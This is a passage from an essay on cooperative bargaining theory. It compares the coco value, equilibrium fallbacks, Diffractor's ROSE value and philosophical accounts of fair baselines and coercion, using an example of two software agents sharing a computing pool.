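Kalai and Kalai derived the coco value from axioms, so anyone who rejects the payment for harmless-looking blackmail must reject at least one of them. Diffractor rejects *monotonicity in actions*, the axiom that a player never loses by gaining an action. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, lists a similar axiom among Nash's from 1953, under which restricting a player's strategies cannot increase the value of the game to that player.

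The proof uses this axiom twice. In the pool where B can delete files for free, the first step gives A a new action that immediately pays the agents (35, 85). By the axiom, A can't lose from this, and because the best total is still $120, B can't gain. The second step removes all of B's actions except grabbing and deleting. By the axiom, B can't gain from that either. But B now finishes at least $50 ahead of A whatever A does. Two other axioms imply that a player with a guaranteed lead of $50 must be at least $50 ahead in the solution, so B gets at least $85 of the $120. Since neither change could have helped B, it must get at least $85 in the original game too. The same argument with the roles reversed guarantees A $35.

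Diffractor rejects the second change. If B's only alternative to a deal were to grab and delete, A might sensibly pay it $85 to accept one. That doesn't mean A should pay as much when B could leave the files alone.

The game of Chicken shows how an extra action can hurt the player who has it. Two drivers head towards each other, and each would rather go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. If one car has no steering wheel, the other driver will swerve. Adding a steering wheel to that car lets the other driver demand that its driver swerve some of the time, which may leave its driver worse off.

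Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that the axiom fails when players act without an agreement. They defend it for arbitration, where rewarding players for revealing all their options helps the arbitrator find the highest total. This is a good reason to reward B for revealing a more efficient way to use the pool, but a much weaker reason to reward it for revealing that it can delete A's files, because deleting them adds nothing to the total.

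### Fallbacks that the agents would really use

Diffractor's alternative keeps the equal split but requires the fallbacks to form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each agent's action is the best for itself given what the other does. If negotiation failed, B would then do what it said it would, because no other action would serve it better.

If deleting A's files costs B even a cent, B has no reason to delete them once talks have failed. In the only equilibrium, both agents grab and leave the files alone, so the split returns to (55, 65). The table compares the three ways of setting the baseline.

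| Cost to B of deleting A's files | Security levels | Coco value | Equilibrium fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (35, 85) | (35, 85) | from (35, 85) to (55, 65) |
| $10 | (35, 85) | (40, 80) | (55, 65) |
| $40 or more | (35, 85) | (55, 65) | (55, 65) |

The entry for a deletion that involves no loss to B is a range because B doesn't care whether it deletes the files. Deleting them, leaving them alone and deciding by lottery are all equilibria. The requirement therefore doesn't settle the case that started the argument, although a small loss to B would be enough to settle it. Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, deals directly with threats that an agent can carry out at no loss to itself.

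Many games have several equilibria even when every action has a downside. Chicken has one in which the first driver swerves and another in which the second does, and each would be a good baseline for the driver who goes straight. Diffractor prefers *correlated equilibria*, in which the players may follow a shared random signal as long as neither would gain by ignoring it. One example is a traffic light that sends each driver straight half of the time. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. But having more candidates makes it harder to choose a baseline, and Diffractor has no principled way to pick a fair one.

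Larger groups add another difficulty, because what a coalition could get on its own depends on what everyone else does. The outsiders might act as one block, as separate individuals or as several rival teams, and Diffractor also leaves open which of these to assume.

Treutlein gives a three-player example in which the equilibrium baseline leads to no stable deal. In the only equilibrium, each player pursues its own goal and the payoffs are (5, 5, 15). A deal worth (6, 6, 17) would be better for everyone. But the first two players can make a separate deal that gives them 8 each and leaves the third with 5, so neither will accept less than 8. The third won't accept less than its baseline of 15, and no feasible deal satisfies all three. The third player's baseline assumes that the other two don't cooperate with each other, but nothing prevents them from cooperating.

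As a remedy, Treutlein suggests giving each player the best payoff it can secure when the others make whichever efficient deals among themselves are worst for it. The others may then ignore a player's interests but may not harm it for the sake of a threat. He shows that a stable deal exists under this rule if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from all the players. The pool does not meet that condition, because A's gain from grabbing depends on whether B grabs too.

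### Committing to the harsher fallback

Diffractor argues for equilibrium fallbacks on the grounds that B picks deletion as its fallback only because it expects A to give in. If talks sometimes failed, B would have to carry out its threat and would wish it had chosen a different fallback. A commenter on Diffractor's post replied that an agent may be free to choose its whole policy in advance. Updateless and functional decision theory, for example, recommend the policy that does best overall, even if it sometimes requires an act the agent would rather not carry out at the time. In Chicken, such an agent might commit to going straight if bargaining breaks down, because this commitment gets it a better bargain. The harsh fallback is then part of a rational plan, and the coco value doesn't rest on an absurd hypothetical.

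On these numbers, the commenter is right as long as A gives in. Suppose deleting A's files costs B $10. With deletion as its fallback, B gets $80 if the talks succeed and $10 if they fail. Without it, B gets $65 if they succeed and $20 if they fail. The harsh policy is better for B on average unless the talks fail more than 60 percent of the time, so B's regret after an occasional failure is not evidence that the policy was a mistake.

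But A can choose a policy too. If A always bargains from (10, 20) and ignores the deletion, B gains nothing from its commitment and loses $10 whenever the talks fail. Treutlein thinks it reasonable to assume that rational agents refuse to give in to coercion, and concludes that they should not measure their gains from a point the other side has set by a threat. He also doubts that the threat point suits bargaining between humans, who often can't credibly commit to an act that would hurt them. AI agents may find this easier if they can show each other their code, but that would help A commit to ignoring threats as much as it would help B commit to making them. If both commit, the talks fail and the agents end up with (−30, 10). The commenter's argument shows that B's commitment can be rational, but not that A's best response is to pay.

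The same commenter raised a second problem. If only equilibrium fallbacks count, an agent gains by changing its preferences before the talks. B's owner could program B to enjoy deleting A's files slightly more than B loses by doing so, and B would then sincerely choose to delete them if the talks failed. The commenter considered this argument weak because the agents may have reasons to misrepresent their preferences under the other rules as well.

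Treutlein studies whether agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate might cooperate because their decisions are correlated. They need some idea of what each would do without cooperation, and he considers both the Nash equilibrium and the threat point as this baseline. He found that Nash's bargaining solution, when it starts from the threat point, can leave a player worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

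In his example, both players get 3 in the equilibrium. The second player's best threat is to switch to an action that lowers its own payoff to 2 and the first player's to −3. Nash's rule, starting from (−3, 2), gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75, so the first player gets less than in the equilibrium. A also does worse in the pool if B can delete files worth $100 to A instead of $40. The split then gives A $5 and B $115, while A would get $10 from an ordinary scramble for hours.

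This weakens the main argument for measuring gains from a baseline, which is that nobody has to accept a loss. A gets $5, which is better than the −$90 it would get if B carried out the threat, but $5 less than it would have if neither agent had threatened or agreed to anything. Treutlein nonetheless lists the choice of the right default as a fundamental unsolved problem. He expects threats to matter less among agents who can't communicate, but his example with three players counts against the equilibrium baseline.

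Another comment on Diffractor's post proposes using what actually happens when bargaining fails as the baseline. If the agents always reach a deal, nobody observes that outcome, so the comment suggests assuming that talks occasionally fail and taking the baseline from those failures. For a pool that the agents share every day, one could record what happens on days without a deal. But the record would include any threats the agents carried out, so an agent could influence the baseline by behaving badly on those days.

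### Shares that follow power

In all of these models, the conflict determines only the baseline, and the agents split the surplus above it equally (or by Nash's rule if they can't make side payments). Esteban and Sákovics (2008) argue in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict* that power in the conflict should also determine how the agents divide the surplus.

Their example is an inheritance of ten euros. If two siblings fight over it, they waste seven euros on lawyers, and the sibling with the better lawyer gets two euros while the other gets one. If they avoid the fight and split the seven euros saved equally, the stronger sibling gets 5.50 euros and the weaker 4.50. Esteban and Sákovics instead let the siblings divide the money in stages. Each can be sure of getting at least what a fight would bring, so they first hand out those three euros and then bargain only over the remaining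 seven. A fight over the seven would again give the stronger sibling twice as much as the weaker, so they can divide another part in that ratio, and so on until nothing is left. The stronger sibling ends up with 6.67 euros and the weaker with 3.33.

If B got twice as much as A in every such scramble, the same procedure would divide the $120 from the pool into (40, 80). This gives B a lead of $40, whereas an equal split of the gains over mutual grabbing would keep B's lead at $10. Following Thomas Hobbes, Esteban and Sákovics present this as an account of which agreements people can reach, and they direct moral judgement at the initial conditions rather than at the agreements. Their argument depends on how a fight over the remainder would go. If B's advantage came from a trick that works only once, later rounds would not favour it by two to one.

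Neither side fights in these models, because both know exactly what a fight would bring. Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, drops that assumption. He lets either side in Rubinstein's alternating-offers model try to impose a settlement by force, which gives that side everything with some probability and nothing otherwise. Using force brings losses, and each side knows only how large its own would be.

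Suppose A and B would agree on (60, 60) without force, but B can try to seize the whole $120 and would succeed 70 percent of the time. A seizure is worth $84 to B on average, minus its cost. If A knew that the cost was $10, it could offer $74 and avoid the fight. Since A doesn't know the cost, a lower offer saves it money if B accepts but raises the risk of a fight. In Powell's equilibrium, A makes the single offer that best balances the saving against the risk, and B accepts unless its cost is low enough to make fighting worthwhile.

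If B's chance of success were 50 percent, a seizure would be worth $60 minus the cost, so neither agent would gain from it and the risk of a fight would be zero. Powell finds that when both sides are risk-neutral, this risk stays the same or rises as the expected result of a fight moves further from the division they would have agreed on without force. An even balance of power is therefore safe in the pool only because the agents would also have divided the money evenly. If bargaining without force gave A $36 and B $84, a 70 percent chance of success for B would be safe, and an even balance would give A a reason to fight.

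## A bargaining value that costless threats do not change

Under the coco value, B receives $85 instead of $65 if it can delete A's files at no cost to itself. Diffractor designed the *ROSE value*, short for random-order surplus extraction, to remove this reward. Diffractor posted it on the forum LessWrong, and it has not been peer reviewed. Diffractor is unsure whether the formula is the right way to handle threats or only close to it.

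The value must satisfy *threat resistance*. Suppose the players in any game are given buttons, so that along with its ordinary action, player *i* can destroy any amount of player *j*'s payoff up to a cap *D*<sub>*ij*</sub>, without changing its own payoff. A rule is threat-resistant if it assigns the same payoffs with the buttons as without them, for all finite caps. The caps can be unequal, and Diffractor explained in a comment that one player may have a powerful button while the other's does nothing.

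Other recent work still takes threats into account. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) shows that only one value for its class of games satisfies five axioms. One of them, "weak balanced threats", concerns what the players could do to each other.

### When only B can act

Suppose B alone decides who uses the twelve hours, and A can only offer money. B's favourite plan is to use them all itself, for payoffs of (0, 60). Giving them all to A produces the best total, with payoffs of (120, 0). Under the ROSE value, A pays B just enough to make B willing to give A the hours, which is $60, so the result is (60, 60). In general, B gets the most it could earn without a deal, and A gets the rest of the best total.

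The coco value gives (30, 90) here, because B also receives half of the $60 that the deal adds. If B can also delete $40 worth of A's files, the coco value becomes (10, 110). The ROSE value stays at (60, 60), because deleting files doesn't increase what B can earn on its own.

Diffractor rejected the seemingly simpler method of assuming that B would follow its favourite plan if the talks failed, and splitting the gains over that plan equally, because a tiny change in preferences can then have a large effect. If B came to value deleting the files at one cent, its favourite plan would change from (0, 60) to (−40, 60.01), and the split would jump from (30, 90) to about (10, 110), while the ROSE value would move by one cent.

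### Why no other division fits

For this simple case, Diffractor proves that the ROSE value is the only solution that satisfies five axioms:

- *Security*: each agent gets at least its security level.
- *Threat resistance*: free destruction buttons change nothing.
- *Redundancy*: an extra action changes nothing if B could already produce the same payoffs.
- *Efficiency*: the agents reach the best total.
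- *Monotonicity for B*: B never loses by gaining an action.

The last axiom is a restricted form of the one that Diffractor gave up in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. It is more plausible here because A can respond to B's new actions only by paying. With the numbers from the pool, the proof has four steps:

1. Start with a smaller game, in which B can either press a settlement button that pays (60, 60) or choose a division that gives A at least six hours. A gets at least $60 whatever B does, and B can secure $60 by pressing the button. The total never exceeds $120, so the solution must be (60, 60).
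2. Give B buttons that destroy any amount of either agent's payoff. By threat resistance, the solution is still (60, 60).
3. Add the divisions that give A fewer than six hours. B could already produce their payoffs by settling and then destroying something. To reach (0, 60), for example, it would settle and destroy A's $60. By redundancy, nothing changes.
4. Remove the settlement button and the destruction buttons, which leaves the original game. B has lost actions, so it can't get more than $60, but it can still secure $60 by using all the hours itself. It therefore gets exactly $60, and by efficiency A gets the other $60.

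The coco value fails at the second step, where the buttons would raise B's payoff. An equal split over B's favourite plan can pass the first three steps if B chooses the settlement whenever it is indifferent. This split fails at the fourth step, because losing the settlement button would raise B's payoff from $60 to $90.

### When both agents can act

With two active agents, the result may depend on who moves first. Diffractor gives one agent the *initiative*, meaning that this agent fixes its action first and the other responds. The responder does whatever is best for itself unless the first agent pays it to do something else.

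An action's *extractable surplus* is the highest total payoff the responder could bring about, minus the most the responder could earn by responding selfishly. The first agent can keep this amount after paying the responder just enough to cooperate.

| Fixed action | Best total after the response | Responder's best selfish payoff | Extractable surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps its quota | 90 | 50 | 40 |
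| A grabs | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| A stands aside | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| B keeps its quota | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| B grabs | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| B stands aside | 120 | 120 | 0 |

Write *S*<sub>A</sub> and *S*<sub>B</sub> for the most that each agent can extract, and *T* for the best total. The ROSE value is then

A gets *T*/2 + (*S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub>)/2 and B gets *T*/2 − (*S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub>)/2.

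Here *T* is 120, *S*<sub>A</sub> is 100 and *S*<sub>B</sub> is 50, so the split is (85, 35). (An agent may also fix a lottery over its actions, but in the pool no lottery does better than grabbing.)

The formula averages the outcomes of the two possible orders. If A goes first, it grabs and pays B $20 to stand aside, which gives (100, 20). If B goes first, it grabs and could pay A $10 to stand aside, keeping $50. That would total only $60, so A instead offers to use all the hours itself and guarantee B the same $50, which gives (70, 50). The average of the two outcomes is (85, 35).

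The ROSE value is also an equal split of the gains over a baseline. Each agent does worse when the other goes first, and the baseline consists of these lower payoffs, (70, 20). An agreement adds $30 to the total, and giving each agent half of that again yields (85, 35). Diffractor connects this baseline with a strategy for refusing unfair splits, in which each agent stops the other from getting more than the refusing agent considers fair.

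Now let B delete $40 worth of A's files at no cost. Each term in the formula stays the same:

- *T* is still 120, because the best outcome involves no deletion.
- *S*<sub>A</sub> is still 100. If A grabs, the best total is 120, and the most B can earn selfishly is $20 whether or not it deletes the files.
- *S*<sub>B</sub> is still 50. If B grabs and deletes, the best total falls from 60 to 20, but A's best selfish payoff also falls by 40, from 10 to −30. The difference is the same as before.

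The split therefore remains (85, 35). The ability to delete files is worth nothing to B, so B wouldn't buy it for $15, and A has no reason to pay for a backup.

The derivation assumes that the responder cannot commit in advance to punish certain actions. If it could, the first agent could commit to ignoring or punishing that commitment, and so on without end. Diffractor stops at the first level, where the responder simply maximises its own payoff, because at every higher level agents have a reason to extort each other. This excludes many threats from the model. Someone who thinks a rational agent may commit to a harsh policy, as a commenter on the earlier post did, could reject this assumption.

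The responder also sees only the probabilities the first agent chose, not the resulting action. Otherwise the rule could misstate what an agent can guarantee itself. In one example, A calls heads, tails or pass, and B calls heads or tails. A wins $1 from B if the calls match, loses $1 if they differ, and wins 50 cents by passing. A can guarantee itself at most 50 cents. But if the responder could see the first agent's call, A would get 50 cents by going first and $1 by going second, an average of 75 cents.

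The ROSE value reduces the reward for changing an agent's preferences before the talks, but doesn't remove it. If the agents measure their gains from an equilibrium, B's owner can shift the split by about $20 by making B value the deletion at one cent. Under the ROSE value, the same change brings B only one cent. But if the owner makes B value the deletion at $39, the ROSE value gives (46, 74), so B gets $39 more for an act that it never carries out.

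### Threats with conditions attached

The destruction buttons lower A's payoff by the same amount whatever A does. A *conditional threat* lowers A's payoff only if A responds in a way B dislikes. Suppose B can grab and have its software delete the $40 of files unless A stands aside. A's best selfish response is to stand aside and get nothing, since grabbing would leave it with −$30. The best total is 60, so B can extract 60 instead of 50, and the split becomes (80, 40).

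B gains $5 from this threat. Threatening to delete files worth $10 would have been enough, because grabbing would then be no better for A than standing aside, and threatening to delete files worth $1,000 would bring B no more. An agent can never extract more than its highest payoff in the game without side payments, which is $60 for B and $120 for A. An agent thus gains from a conditional threat in proportion to what the other agent's compliance is worth to it, and increasing the threatened harm helps only until the harm is large enough to secure that compliance.

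| What the agents can do | Coco value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original actions | (55, 65) | (85, 35) |
| B can delete A's files | (35, 85) | (85, 35) |
| B can delete them unless A stands aside | (35, 85) | (80, 40) |
| Each can delete the other's files unless the other stands aside | (55, 65) | (90, 30) |
| B can give A $40 of value if A stands aside | (55, 65) | (80, 40) |

The last row shows why it is hard to exclude conditional threats. Suppose B cannot delete anything, but can grab and also do A a favour worth $40, at no cost to itself, if A stands aside. A then gets $40 by standing aside, the total is $100, and B can again extract $60. The ROSE value is the same for this reward as for the threat. Threatening to delete the files unless A stands aside is equivalent to deleting them in every case and then offering to restore them if A stands aside. A threat-resistant rule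 must disregard the deletion, so if it pays B for offering rewards, it must also pay B for the threat.

Grabbing works partly like a conditional threat. When A grabs instead of standing aside, B's payoff falls by $40 if B grabs too, by $20 if B keeps to its quota, and not at all if B stands aside. This is one reason A gets as much as $85. An agent's power to make the other's alternatives worse still affects the ROSE value, even when nobody has a delete button.

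A rule also probably should not resist every conditional threat. Suppose A could break into B's store and take its gold, but B can defend the store so that A would lose more by trying than the gold is worth. B's defence harms A only if A breaks in, so it has the same form as a conditional threat, but few people would want a rule that disregards it. If A could put the gold to better use, then under the ROSE value B gives A the gold and A pays B what B could have made from it.

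### The baker who has already baked

A baker has a loaf that he can give to a customer or throw away. He has no use for it, and the customer values it at $5. If the customer can do nothing but pay, the ROSE value gives the baker a cent, because his best payoff without a deal is zero. The $1 he spent on ingredients doesn't change this, since it is gone either way. The coco value gives him $2.50 because it counts his power to throw the loaf away.

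The baker could phone the customer before he bakes. At that point he can still save the $1, so she would have to promise him $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want bread, she could pay $1.01 in any case or $2.02 when she buys. Either way, he covers his ingredients but makes almost no profit. Splitting the bill is also harder if she might want the bread a lot or only slightly, because in each case she would prefer to pay less than her share.

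The result depends on how one describes the sale. Diffractor says that when two people value an item at $5 and $13, the ROSE value agrees with the usual bargaining rules and sets the price halfway between, at $9. That description treats the sale as a bargaining problem, in which nothing changes hands unless both sides accept the same terms. The baker can then set a take-it-or-leave-it price of $5, while the customer can insist on paying nothing. Each can extract the full $5, so they split it and the loaf costs $2.50.

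A price of this kind is a conditional threat, because the baker will withhold the loaf unless the customer pays. The baker profits from the same feature that lets B profit from threatening A's files. The choice of description matters just as much for the pool that B controls. If A can only pay, the split is (60, 60). If the agents must agree on terms and B otherwise keeps all the hours, the split is (30, 90), the same as the coco value. Diffractor's uniqueness proof covers only the first description and gives no reason to prefer it to the second.

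### Bargaining without side payments

When the agents can trade only hours, computing the ROSE value requires an exchange rate between their payoffs. The slope of the Pareto frontier at a proposed deal gives this rate. The deal is a *ROSE point* if computing the ROSE value as if the agents could pay each other at that rate gives the same deal.

On a straight frontier, this leads to the midpoint between the best deal for A that B would still accept and the best deal for B that A would still accept. With the disagreement point at (20, 10), those deals are (100, 10) and (20, 50), and the midpoint is (60, 30), or six hours each. Nash's rule gives the same answer.

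The two rules differ when failure would be terrible for one agent. If A owes a $1,000 penalty when the talks fail, the disagreement point is (−1,000, 10), and Nash's rule gives B all twelve hours. The ROSE value gives A five hours, the same as with a fallback of $0. The penalty makes no difference because, with a fallback of $0, A would already accept any division. Diffractor regards a fallback as a limit on what the other side can demand, so making failure worse for an agent changes the deal only if it changes that limit.

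Every ROSE point is at least as good for both agents as a coin toss in which the winner picks its favourite among the deals that the loser would accept. Diffractor suggests this as a practical test for any deal, and deals chosen by Nash's rule can fail it. If A can use at most eight hours, the coin toss leads to either (80, 20) or (20, 50), an average of (50, 35). Nash's rule still gives (60, 30), so B would do better with the coin toss.

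A curved or kinked frontier can have several ROSE points. Suppose two agents get nothing without a deal and can agree on payoffs of (0, 10), (6, 8), (8, 6) or (10, 0), or on a lottery over these outcomes. The ROSE points, rounded to two decimals, are (5, 8.33), (6, 8), (7, 7), (8, 6) and (8.33, 5), so the agents can still disagree about which one to choose.

Diffractor proposes that the agents bargain again over which point to choose. In this example, each agent gets at least 5 at every ROSE point, so they can use (5, 5) as the new disagreement point, which leaves (7, 7) as the only ROSE point. In other games, each round may narrow the range without reducing it to one point. Diffractor expects the remaining stakes to shrink quickly enough that the agents could stop after about ten rounds with little loss, but has not proved this. A stubborn agent could still risk the whole deal over the last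 small difference. The coco value also has several solutions in some games without side payments, but only one in a pure bargaining problem.

### Three or more players

Diffractor first extended the formula to larger groups with Harsanyi's method, which gives each player its average contribution to the coalitions it joins. The method can leave a player below its security level.

In Diffractor's example, a group house contains a bomb that will explode unless someone pays it $1. The bomb counts as a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. Two housemates each value the house at $100. When the bomb joins one housemate against the other, it lowers that coalition's value by $1, because the coalition now has to bear the bomb's loss instead of leaving it to the other side. When it joins nobody or both, it contributes zero. Its average contribution is about −33 cents, and approaches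 −$1 with many housemates. The bomb could guarantee itself 0 by exploding, so it would reject the deal and destroy the house.

The final version puts the players in a random order. Each player fixes its action knowing how those after it will respond and what it would have to pay them to cooperate. It receives what it adds to the group of players before it, and its ROSE value is the average of this amount over all orders. With two players, this gives the same result as the earlier formula. In the group house, the bomb gets 0 in every order and each housemate gets $99.50, so the housemates together pay the bomb exactly the $1 it needs.

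Diffractor proves that under this version every player gets at least its security level, the payoffs add up to the best total, and free destruction buttons still change nothing. A less welcome result is that no player ever gets more than its highest payoff in the game without side payments, so a player who could help everyone a great deal but has little to gain itself receives little for it, as the baker did. This limit also blocks Diffractor's general existence proof for games without side payments, so it remains open whether every such game has a ROSE point. There is also no uniqueness proof for larger groups. Diffractor later adapted the four-step argument to two active players, but found its axioms too contrived to be fully satisfying.

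In a comment on the ROSE post, Diffractor reported a new candidate that seemed to escape conditional threats, and then found that it didn't. Diffractor wrote in the same comment that a second candidate "provably evades" them, but that much work remained. By the end of 2024, Diffractor had moved on to posts about robust optimisation and updateless decision theory without publishing the second candidate as a post, so nobody else could check the claim.

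## What makes a starting point fair

The coco value and the ROSE value both start from what the agents can do. Some philosophers think a baseline also needs a justification, and that a correct forecast of what would happen without a deal doesn't provide one.

### Threat advantage

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) illustrates the problem with two musicians from a 1955 book by R. B. Braithwaite. Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and they have to divide the evenings between them. Matthew would rather have both of them play at once than neither, while Luke prefers silence to the noise. Matthew therefore has less to fear if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite's analysis gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls then supposes that Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and that Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. The same analysis now lets Matthew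 play as often as he likes. Rawls concludes that the analysis lacks a morally acceptable status quo.

B is in Matthew's position. A scramble for hours hurts B less than it hurts A, so B gets $20 more when they bargain from the scramble instead of from the quotas.

Rawls also argues more formally that principles of justice must rank people's conflicting claims by facts about them that are independent of their power to intimidate. A fight would also produce a ranking, but people accept principles of justice to avoid settling their claims by force and cunning. This is closer to an assumption about what justice is for than to a proof, and Rawls writes that a definition can't settle any fundamental question. His solution is to have people choose principles behind a *veil of ignorance*, where they don't know their talents, their social position or even their goals, and so have no threat advantage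 to use.

Someone who sees moral rules as a deal that benefits everyone can reply that the strong also need a reason to accept it. The economist James Buchanan took this view in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). In the chapter *Constitutional Contract*, he remarks that economists like to begin by asserting that property rights are well defined, which skips the question of how people got them. He starts from anarchy. An article on Econlib explains that people in anarchy waste resources and lives on predation and defence, and that what each person manages to hold is the "natural distribution" from which they negotiate a social contract. In the pool, that distribution is (10, 20).

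Buchanan allowed for this distribution to be unequal. *Something Troubling in James Buchanan's Theory* (Lemieux, 2014) quotes a passage in which Buchanan adds that people may be unable to agree on property rights until some have made one-sided transfers to others. For example, if B were good enough at grabbing to earn $35 in a scramble, it would refuse quotas worth only $30 to it unless A first gave it more than $5. Lemieux found the passage "intriguing or troubling".

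In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan argues that the terms of a continuing contract depend on real or perceived differences between people. Because these differences vary from group to group, he sees no ideal general standard for judging a legal order. He instead judges an order by whether people's rights stay within the limits of what they could expect from a renegotiation.

Buchanan's baseline has a practical advantage when nobody enforces the quotas. B gets $45 under the deal that starts from the quotas. It could start grabbing again, accept $20 for a while, and hope to renegotiate to the scramble deal, which gives it $65. A has no similar way to move from the scramble deal to the quota deal, because it can't make B respect the quotas.

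### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, also tried to derive moral rules from a bargain between self-interested people, but he rejected both Buchanan's starting point and Harsanyi's threat point. He thought the starting position must exclude whatever anyone gained by making others worse off. He adapted this condition, known as the *Lockean proviso*, from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke's requirement that people who take land or goods from nature leave "enough, and as good" for others. The proviso forbids people from bettering their own situation by worsening someone else's, but allows them to worsen another's situation if necessary to avoid worsening their own.

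Gauthier argued that rational people would accept this constraint because it affects whether others will keep a deal after making it. Most agreements are worth something only if the parties keep them even when they could profit from cheating. In a passage quoted in *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog post about the book, Gauthier imagines someone who seizes the products of his labour and then proposes a deal. He writes, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." He thinks rational agents should be *narrowly compliant*, meaning they keep fair agreements but not every agreement that is better than nothing. Someone who deals with such agents can't expect to profit for long from a position gained by predation.

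The $40 worth of files that B can delete at no cost show how this might work. With the threat point as the baseline, A pays B $85 instead of $65. A has a reason to pay the extra $20 for as long as B can reach the files. Once A has a backup, it no longer has a reason to pay the extra, and an agreement meant to cover a year of sharing the pool breaks down. Gauthier claims that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable in this way because it depends on ideologies, entrenched history or differences in technology.

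The proviso clearly excludes the deletion from the baseline. A would have its files if B did not exist, so B would be using A's loss to improve its own position. The hours are harder to settle, because Gauthier judges whether someone is worse off against what they would have had without the other party. With the whole pool to itself, A could earn $120 and B could earn $60. These payoffs add up to $180, more than the pool can produce, so they can't serve as the baseline. Neither agent ends up better off by grabbing hours than it would have been alone, so the proviso, taken literally, doesn't forbid the scramble.

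This changes once each agent has a right to six hours. If A were absent, B would have its own six hours, worth $30. If B grabs while A keeps to its quota, it earns $50 and leaves A with nothing, which the proviso forbids. The baseline is then (60, 30) and the deal is (75, 45). Gauthier thought the proviso could itself create rights in persons and property, but that is easier to see for files that A made than for a pool that both agents found at the same time.

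### Does rationality require the proviso?

Torek (1994) points to a gap between the two parts of Gauthier's argument. The claim about compliance shows at most that the starting position must be free of coercion, so Gauthier has to add the proviso to specify the position. Several positions could be free of coercion, such as equal quotas or a division by who asked first, and A's refusal to comply with a coerced deal gives no reason to prefer one of them over another.

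Gauthier's argument about compliance applies only to deals that depend on continued voluntary cooperation. If A pays the $85 in advance and the scheduler then assigns the hours automatically, neither agent has anything left to comply with. Software agents can arrange many deals this way. The argument is stronger for long relationships in which neither side can check everything the other does.

A must also have a reason to be narrowly compliant. One benefit is that an agent known to keep only fair deals may discourage others from threatening it. But B could equally keep only deals that reflect its power. If neither gives way, they make no deal, and A's fairer baseline doesn't make its policy more profitable than B's, so something other than self-interest has to favour Gauthier's version.

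The proviso also lets agents keep their natural advantages. Suppose A earns twice as much per hour because its developers wrote better software. Writing it harmed nobody, so A can start from (60, 30) and keep its $30 lead. A purely self-interested B could ask why it should accept this lead when it could improve its terms by grabbing. Gauthier can answer that grabbing takes advantage of A, but the theory was supposed to give B a reason to care about that.

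Gauthier and Buchanan both defend their baselines partly on the grounds that the resulting deals would last, and each has a plausible case. The stronger side has a reason to reopen an agreement that ignores power, but the weaker side has a reason to cheat if the agreement rewards power. Which danger is greater depends on how long the power lasts and how easily the weaker side can cheat, so stability is a poor justification for a baseline meant to be fair in every case.

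### Threats and offers

Gauthier's condition that the starting point be free of coercion requires a test for coercion. Nozick's 1969 essay provides one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on coercion. Roughly, one party coerces another if it wants to stop the other from doing something, credibly announces a consequence that would make doing it less attractive, and the other refrains at least partly for that reason. A failed attempt is not coercion on this account.

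A credible announcement of this kind could also be an ordinary offer. "I will grab unless you pay me" and "I will hold back if you pay me" can describe the same proposal. To tell whether it is a threat, we compare the half that the recipient likes less with a baseline. A robber who will hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her money is making a threat, because people can normally keep their money without getting hurt. A travel agent who will provide no holiday unless the customer pays is making an offer, because people don't normally get free holidays.

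Suppose B proposes that both agents keep to their quotas if A pays it $25. If A refuses, both grab and A gets $10. The proposal is an offer if the agents have always grabbed, and a threat if A has a right to its six hours, which are worth $60. Nozick's rule is to judge a proposal against the course of events that the recipient prefers. A prefers the quotas, so the proposal is a threat under this rule.

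This rule doesn't always favour the moral baseline. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses Nozick's case of a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20. One day, the supplier demands that the addict also perform a disagreeable task. If morality requires the supplier to sell no drugs at all, the addict loses nothing by refusing, relative to the moral baseline. But the addict prefers the usual sale, and Nozick classifies the proposal as a threat.

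Using the expected course of events as the baseline can give odd results in ordinary trade. Say B has sold A its six hours for $45 every day and now asks for $50. If A refuses, it earns $60 from its own hours instead of the $75 it is used to. B has threatened A under Nozick's rule, although B has only raised a price. Harry Frankfurt objected to the expected baseline for this reason, and Zimmerman agrees that a price increase is merely unattractive when the buyer can get a better price elsewhere.

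Zimmerman also thinks that Nozick wrongly explains why coercion is bad. People who argue about whether a low wage is coercive think they are arguing about freedom. If coercion depended on rights, they would first have to settle who had a right to what, and by then whether the wage was coercive would matter little. He prefers a baseline without moral content, based on what the recipient could have done if the other party had not interfered. In an example from the encyclopedia entry, a destitute person on an island accepts a job for a pittance. The job improves the person's situation, but if the employer has been preventing anyone from building boats, the job should be compared with being able to build a boat and leave.

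Zimmerman's test has the same problem as Gauthier's proviso when applied to the pool. A could use all twelve hours without interference from B, and B could use all twelve without interference from A. Each agent's demand for payment would then count as coercive. To say that B interferes with A only when B takes more than six hours, we must already know that the other six belong to A.

Alan Wertheimer openly accepted a moral baseline. In his account, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be. It is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. If A could rent computing time worth $55 elsewhere, B's demand for $25 would still be a threat, but it would not be coercive because A could reasonably refuse it.

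A program can't follow an instruction to ignore threats when setting the baseline until somebody has specified a baseline for recognising threats. That may well be the same baseline the program has to set.

### Shares of the resource

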